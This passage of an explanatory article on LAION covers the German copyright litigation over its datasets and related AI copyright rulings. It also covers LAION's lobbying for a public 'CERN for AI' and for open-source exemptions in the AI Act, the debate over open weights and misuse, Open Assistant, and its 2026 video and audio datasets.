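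Koch explained that the court must refer unresolved questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German judges as poised to refer questions on text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exemption. A referral would delay the outcome considerably. A Budapest court that referred questions about Google's chatbot to the Court of Justice in 2025 was still waiting for the judgment in early December 2026.

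Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. At the hearing, the court said only that it would announce a date later. The decision could be a final judgment or just an order referring questions to the EU Court of Justice.

### Copying for a dataset and copying in training

LAION copied Kneschke's photograph once, to score how well it matched its description. A developer who downloads the photograph through LAION's link makes another copy, and training software loads that copy into memory, usually several times. A court can also ask whether the finished model contains a copy. Copying may be lawful at some of these stages and not at others, and a victory for LAION would settle only whether its own copy was lawful.

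The Munich Regional Court drew this distinction on 11 November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in GEMA v OpenAI (42 O 14139/24). GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. According to the editors' headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, section 44b covers copying to assemble training material but not copying in the training itself, because that does more than prepare for text and data mining. The ruling therefore supports LAION in Kneschke's case, which concerns only copying to assemble training material.

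OpenAI has appealed. Legal scholars disagree about the ruling's other main finding, that a model contains a copy of any text it has memorised. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds the reasoning convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work and that its output does not exist until someone generates it.

On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose software generates songs. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno from copying the songs at issue for training, even in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions and so lacked lawful access to the music, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). LAION is in a better position on lawful access because any visitor to the agency's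 website could see the preview.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may take a more generous view of training than the Munich court. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise its judges, gave his opinion in Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles, and gives as its example an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026). Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the articles, but he answers them anyway. In his view, developers may, as a rule, train language models on protected works under the text and data mining exception (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026).

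*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits Szpunar would put on this freedom. Developers may not draw on plainly illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable reservations, usually made in robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. A reservation in the terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's approach, which depends on what software can do. It would help LAION defend a download from 2021, but would help photographers challenge downloads made today.

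The judges do not have to follow an advocate general, though they often do. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) says that on the hypothetical questions he sometimes expresses "a provisional view only" and may refine it in future cases. Kneschke's suit could be one of those cases if it is referred to the court. It would directly raise the machine-readable reservation, along with the research exception, which Like Company's questions do not cover.

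### The charge of data laundering

Andy Baio, an American writer and technologist, coined the name for the wider complaint against LAION. In August 2022 he and the programmer Simon Willison examined 12 million images from LAION-Aesthetics, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion English pairs. About 47 percent came from 100 websites. Pinterest supplied over a million images, or 8.5 percent, and the stock agency 123RF supplied 497,000. The sample showed that much of the material came from people who sell pictures for a living, though it probably overstates the share of professional work because LAION had selected those images for their visual appeal.

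A month later, in *AI Data Laundering*, Baio argued that technology companies let universities and nonprofits gather data and train models under the more lenient rules for research, and then use the results commercially. His examples were LAION and Stability AI, which had paid for some of LAION's computing, and a Meta video generator trained partly on Shutterstock clips that academics had collected.

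Under section 60d of German copyright law, a research organisation loses the exception if a company both controls it and gets its results on better terms than others. Kneschke pointed to LAION's ties to Stability AI, but the Regional Court found that he had proved neither such influence nor preferential access. The finding on access is hard to dispute, because LAION gave everyone the same links, and Google, a much larger competitor of Stability AI, trained on them too. Influence is less clear, since a donor who pays for most of the computing can have it without giving instructions, but influence alone would not disqualify LAION from the exception.

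The word "laundering" is also misleading because LAION's exception covers only LAION's own copies. Every company that uses the links to train a model makes its own copies of the pictures and needs its own legal basis. In the EU, a commercial developer would have to rely on section 44b or its equivalents in other member states, and respect valid reservations.

Baio's argument is stronger on money and accountability. LAION found and filtered the images for free, and companies such as Stability AI benefited. Photographers who objected to the dataset had to deal with an association that had little money and replied that the dataset contained only links to images. The Hamburg courts did not decide whether the gains were fairly shared, and copyright exceptions are poorly suited to deciding that.

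### Opt-outs after the fact

In September 2022 Spawning, a company founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst with two partners, launched Have I Been Trained, the search site where Kneschke and others found their pictures. Users could also mark images as off limits for training. Stability AI agreed to respect these requests for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning had registered about 80 million images, most of them through partner platforms. That total was equal to about 3.5 percent of the number of English pairs in LAION-5B.

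Such a register works only if developers consult it, and it came too late for the versions of Stable Diffusion already in circulation. Photographers also have to find every copy of their work, including copies on customers' websites. Robots.txt is also of limited use to them, because the website's owner controls the file. Kneschke could not have edited his agency's, let alone those of the businesses that license his pictures.

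Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal that websites can use to refuse AI training. This would remove most of the uncertainty over what counts as machine-readable, at least for pictures on websites that use the signal.

### Memorised images and the suits against Stability AI

Whether a model holds copies of its training images is partly an empirical question, which Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They picked the 350,000 most frequently duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and had version 1.4 generate 500 pictures from each image's caption, a total of 175 million. A model that generates new pictures should produce 500 different ones, so they looked for captions where at least ten results were nearly identical and compared those results with the originals.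 An automatic measure confirmed 94 copies, and checking by eye raised the total to 109.

The 109 reproduced images were about one in 3,200 of those most likely to be memorised. Most of them appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and 58 percent were photographs of a recognisable person. The method could miss copies that other prompts would produce, so 109 is a minimum. Even so, the model probably would not produce a near-exact copy of a stock photograph that appears on a handful of websites. These figures come from a 2022 model and are weak evidence about later ones.

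Two suits against Stability AI depend partly on this question, and LAION's links are central to both, although LAION is not a defendant. The picture agency Getty Images sued in London and in the United States in early 2023, alleging in its American complaint that Stability AI had copied more than 12 million of its photographs. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The location of the computers, not LAION's nonprofit status, therefore protected Stability AI there.

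On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim. It held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point over early versions that had generated its watermark. A week later the Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Vislie (2026) points out that GEMA, unlike Getty, got a full decision on both training and output. The extraction study suggests that neither conclusion fits every work, since a model can hold a recoverable copy of one picture but not of thousands of others. In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty had moved its American suit from Delaware to California that August.

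The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October but let Andersen's main claim against Stability AI continue. She had searched for her name on Have I Been Trained, and he accepted the results as plausible support for her belief that the company had trained on her work. In August 2024 he allowed the artists' revised copyright claims to go forward, including the theory that the model itself contains copies. The statements he considered included a boast by Stability AI's Emad Mostaque that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

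## LAION's campaign for publicly funded, open AI

In the spring of 2023, just before Kneschke sued, LAION began to lobby governments. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later LAION launched a petition for nearly the opposite, asking governments to build a giant public computer so that researchers could train models like GPT-4 and give them away.

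### The petition for a "CERN for AI"

LAION modelled its proposed AI facility on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for a facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the processors used to train AI models. JUWELS, the Jülich supercomputer, had roughly 4,000, according to Hahn in *Open-source AI*. Machine-learning and supercomputing researchers would run the facility, and "democratically elected institutions" in the participating countries would oversee it. Its models would be open source, and researchers could study the training data.

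The petition included no budget. Schuhmann put the cost at $1 billion to $5 billion in an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*. That is $10,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, including buildings, power and staff, so the lower figure would hardly have paid for the chips. He wanted politicians and scientists to elect a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. The board would quickly decide who could use the machine, provided applicants passed "basic security checks".

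The petition also called for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. Recognised experts would carry out high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions, prepare countermeasures and publish their results. But the petition did not explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish, or on what grounds, which is a large omission for a facility meant to give away models as powerful as GPT-4.

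LAION's website called the proposed pause "understandable but untenable". *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the version people signed on openPetition, called it "misguided" and named Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as the monopoly to break. In both versions, LAION argued that companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers lost the ability to check their work. Schuhmann told Smith that legislating a slowdown was "a lost battle". Secret training was a real possibility, but the claim about public researchers is weak, because the proposed pause covered only models stronger than GPT-4 and researchers could have gone on examining every existing model.

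Supporters included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who heads a Swiss AI laboratory, the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face. Two others had close ties to LAION's backer Stability AI: David Ha, then its head of strategy, and Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion. The petition collected 3,627 signatures. Its goal was 10,000, according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. openPetition lists the petition as never submitted, but the timeline on the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023.

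In comments on the petition's page, several opponents objected to LAION's use of scraped pictures, and one asked what data the new models would be trained on, which the petition did not specify. Someone signing as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon, the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher, supported building such a facility but complained that the petition "over-sells one specific AI approach", large language models.

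### The letters on the AI Act

LAION wrote to the European Parliament on 28 April 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act (LAION, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, 2023). LAION feared that Parliament would class all foundation models, the large models on which others build products, as high-risk. According to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), neither the European Commission's proposal nor the member states' position had treated open-source AI as a separate category.

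In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION asked Parliament to exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models sold as a service, and to match the duties for each model to its actual risk. It also asked for the EU to build large public computing facilities for AI research. LAION said it welcomed regulation as such. The letter's supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies.

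In July LAION joined GitHub, Hugging Face and others in a common position on the Act, as Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) records. In September LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) went further, asking the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. One signatory was Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama 2 language model for free download two months earlier.

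The EU's 2024 AI Act grants part of what LAION wanted. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, provided they release the models under a free licence and publish the parameters and information about architecture and use. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations like the one disputed in Kneschke's case. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Models developed solely for scientific research fall outside the Act.

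The EU gave open-source developers their separate category but rejected LAION's position that it should regulate only applications. Developers of the largest models have duties whether or not the models are open. LAION's influence is unclear, since GitHub, Hugging Face and many companies lobbied for similar exemptions.

### Public computers in Europe since 2023

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. LAION's petition had used the same number of chips and the same slogan, but the Commission may not have taken them from it. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, had campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018. The Commission wanted public-private partnerships that would serve companies as well as researchers, while LAION wanted a public institution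 that would publish its models.

*Building CERN for AI*, a later plan by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that such an institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, at least six times Schuhmann's figure. By comparison, the EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, had about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, which also had to cover quantum computers and data infrastructure, according to *Compute for Good*. *Building CERN for AI* also includes tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

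LAION has benefited from public supercomputers. Its recent work ran partly on JUPITER, a newer machine at Jülich with about 24,000 accelerators, and on LEONARDO in Italy, where EuroHPC granted it computing time. Several of its researchers also have EU grants. This is public support for open AI, though it comes as shares of existing machines, for which researchers must apply.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

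LAION presents openness as a safety measure. It argues that outsiders can find faults in open systems, that control of AI by a few companies is itself a danger, and that public bodies can keep a shared facility secure.

For the first of these, LAION compared open AI to Linux, the free operating system whose code anybody can check. Its own datasets are better evidence, because outsiders found the abuse images in LAION-5B, which led to the cleaned version. Researchers also used LAION's data to study whether CLIP recognises objects in unusual pictures, such as sketches, because it learned a general skill or because it saw near-copies of the test pictures in training.

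In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the LAION images that most resembled the test images and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies could not be the main reason for CLIP's performance. A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated LAION's photographs from drawings and other renditions. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, which showed that much of CLIP's apparent versatility came from having seen pictures in the same styles. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run these experiments on OpenAI's own training data.

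All of this evidence concerns open data, and it does not show that publishing a powerful model's weights makes anyone safer. LAION treats the two kinds of openness as one in its letters. The Linux comparison also fails for weights, because a programmer can find the faulty line in Linux and send users a correction, but nobody can read a fault directly from billions of parameters, and people who have copied a model need not accept an update.

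LAION's argument against concentrated control is stronger. Schuhmann told Hahn that depending on a few companies' closed services would be risky for the world, because the companies can change their models without customers knowing. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data, which gave independent safety researchers little information to work from. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology whom Hahn also cites, considered the power of AI's makers a greater danger than that of algorithms, which have no instinct for power. But this does not mean that everyone should have the weights. A public laboratory could give vetted researchers full access to a model without releasing it, which would weaken the companies' monopoly on knowledge.

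The premise about secure facilities has the least support. In May 2020 Jülich itself took JUWELS and other systems offline after a security incident, during a wave of break-ins at European supercomputers. The attackers elsewhere mostly seem to have wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a laboratory holding dangerous models would attract more capable attackers. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* goes well beyond Schuhmann's "basic security checks", calling for strong security at several levels and for staff who have run large AI clusters, most of whom work in industry.

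### Misuse of open models

Image generators give the clearest evidence against open weights. In *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders favoured Stable Diffusion because they could run it on their own computers, where no company could see or block their requests. They could also retrain it on pictures of a particular child. Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, but existing copies kept working.

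Open language models have helped attackers too. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, so closed models contributed as well. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

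Schuhmann had answered this kind of objection in 2023, when Smith asked whether fighting powerful AI with more AI was like fighting gun violence with more guns. He replied that weapons exist to cause damage, while AI is "more like a magic wand" that most people would use well. He said the computer viruses of the 1990s never overwhelmed the internet because most users had an interest in keeping it safe.

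The virus comparison works fairly well for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but it does not work for abuse imagery. Most people's harmless use of image generators does not help a child whose face appears in such a picture, and no software patch can undo the harm.

Schuhmann also asked how one should weigh an AI that could cure cancer within five years against a 0.001 percent chance that it would cause a disaster. He said that he could not make such a decision alone and that it needed a democratic process. On his numbers, release looks right, because even if the disaster killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives, while cancer kills around 10 million people a year. But one of the petition's critics wrote that half of the machine-learning researchers in a survey put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent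 or more, at least 10,000 times his figure. The example also assumes that curing cancer requires releasing the model, but a hospital or public laboratory could use it without publishing the weights.

Schuhmann's optimism about AI comes from how he defines intelligence. In slides titled *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, he defines it as the ability to solve problems, so advancing AI means being able to solve more of them. But he told Smith that AI might control humanoid robots within a decade, and that he feared disruption at work and inequality more than an AI "breaking out".

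### Open Assistant

LAION's most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into practice was Open Assistant, a free alternative to ChatGPT. LAION ran the project with Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular videos about machine learning. A language model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions, so companies pay people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. For Open Assistant, more than 13,500 volunteers took part in this work.

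Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. A volunteer wrote an opening question. Others each wrote a reply as the assistant, and further volunteers continued the conversation from there, forming a tree with several branches at each turn. Volunteers also rated messages for quality, marked spam and offensive text, and ranked competing replies. Because they often disagreed, the software combined their rankings using a voting method that compares replies in pairs. The team could use the best replies as examples for a model to imitate, and the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer.

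The volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with more than 461,000 quality ratings. About seven in ten messages were in English or Spanish. In a survey of 226 contributors, 89 percent were men and the median age was 26. A model learns what counts as a good answer from the rankings, and these mostly reflected the tastes of young men interested in AI.

LAION released the first Open Assistant models on 15 April 2023. When people compared answers, they preferred those of the 12-billion-parameter model 48.3 percent of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 51.7 percent. This was an impressive result for volunteers, but people making such comparisons tend to favour a fluent, helpful tone and can miss factual mistakes. A stronger version used Meta's LLaMA, whose licence did not allow LAION to publish the altered weights, so LAION had to release a file of differences that users combined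 with Meta's original weights.

Kilcher announced the end of the project in October 2023, when companies were already giving away better chat models. The dataset outlasted the project. Dettmers and colleagues used part of it in *QLoRA* (2023) to train Guanaco, which reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on one chatbot test, graded by GPT-4, after a day of training on a single processor. The underlying model was again Meta's. Open Assistant showed that volunteers could collect the data needed to turn a language model into an assistant, but they still needed a company to supply the model.

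### Other models and a reasoning test

The same was true of LeoLM, a family of German language models that LAION released in September 2023 with the research centre hessian.AI. The team built the models by training Meta's Llama 2 further on German text. OpenFlamingo, also from 2023, imitated a Google DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures. It was trained partly on LAION's image-text pairs and reached between 80 and 89 percent of the original's performance on average.

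In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues tested language models on a short puzzle: if Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is two, because Alice counts as well. Most models of the time usually failed, often with confident explanations, and changing only the numbers could sharply change their success rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, answering correctly a little over 60 percent of the time. Newer models that reason at length before answering solve the basic puzzle, so the results describe the models of 2024, but they showed that high scores on standard tests could hide elementary weaknesses. The researchers also found these weaknesses in closed models by asking them questions, so some useful inspection is possible without open weights.

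In 2024, LAION also began developing BUD-E, a voice assistant meant to respond quickly and with empathy, which it later adapted for schools. LAION and the chip maker Intel developed EmoNet, a set of open tools for recognising emotions in faces and voices.

### Video and audio datasets in 2026

LAION returned to web-scale datasets in August 2026 with *LAION-BVD*, short for Big Video Dataset (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl and downloaded 80 million of the videos, or 13.5 million hours. About 97 percent came from YouTube. The team cut some of the videos into 55 million short clips and captioned them with a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. People checked 134 captions and found 79 percent accurate and 2 percent seriously wrong.

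LAION reported that models trained on these clips beat models trained on InternVid, the largest earlier open video dataset, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The advantage shrinks to 2.1 points when both sets of models use the same weight-averaging technique, which is still a good result for data with so little filtering.

LAION-BVD now offers the videos themselves, not just links, to research institutions that accept its terms, for non-commercial research only. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but it removes a protection that LAION-5B gave the people in its pictures, because deleting a video from YouTube does not delete LAION's copy.

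The downloading could also raise legal questions. LAION used yt-dlp, a program that saves videos from streaming sites, and sent its requests through home internet connections, which are harder for a website to block. Bypassing YouTube's download restrictions counted against Suno in Munich. LAION could rely on the research exception, which Suno could not, but that exception also requires lawful access.

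Hochlehnert and colleagues added no safety filters when they collected the videos, because YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate harmful content. Those platforms are better moderated than the web as a whole, but Thiel had already shown that platforms miss some abuse images. Their moderation was therefore a weak reason for LAION to skip its own check, particularly as it now holds and distributes the files.

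In November 2026, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues followed with *LAION-Audio-XL*. They gathered 1.48 billion sound recordings and kept 365 million, each up to 30 seconds long and paired with a caption. The largest model they trained on these pairs, with 340 million parameters, averaged 53.6 percent on 30 audio tasks. LAION's earlier audio model averaged 35.2 percent, and a model more than 20 times the size of the new one averaged 53.5 percent.

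The team took more care over rights this time. All the YouTube recordings, about 80 percent of the initial collection, came from videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse. LAION distributes audio only where the licence allows it, and gives links, captions and metadata for the recordings it crawled itself. Some of these licences may be unreliable, because uploaders may not own the music in their videos. The licences also do not cover the audio files found through Common Crawl. The main filtering steps remove silence, duplicates and recordings that appear in test sets, and reduce the share of common kinds of sound, but none is designed to find abusive or private recordings.
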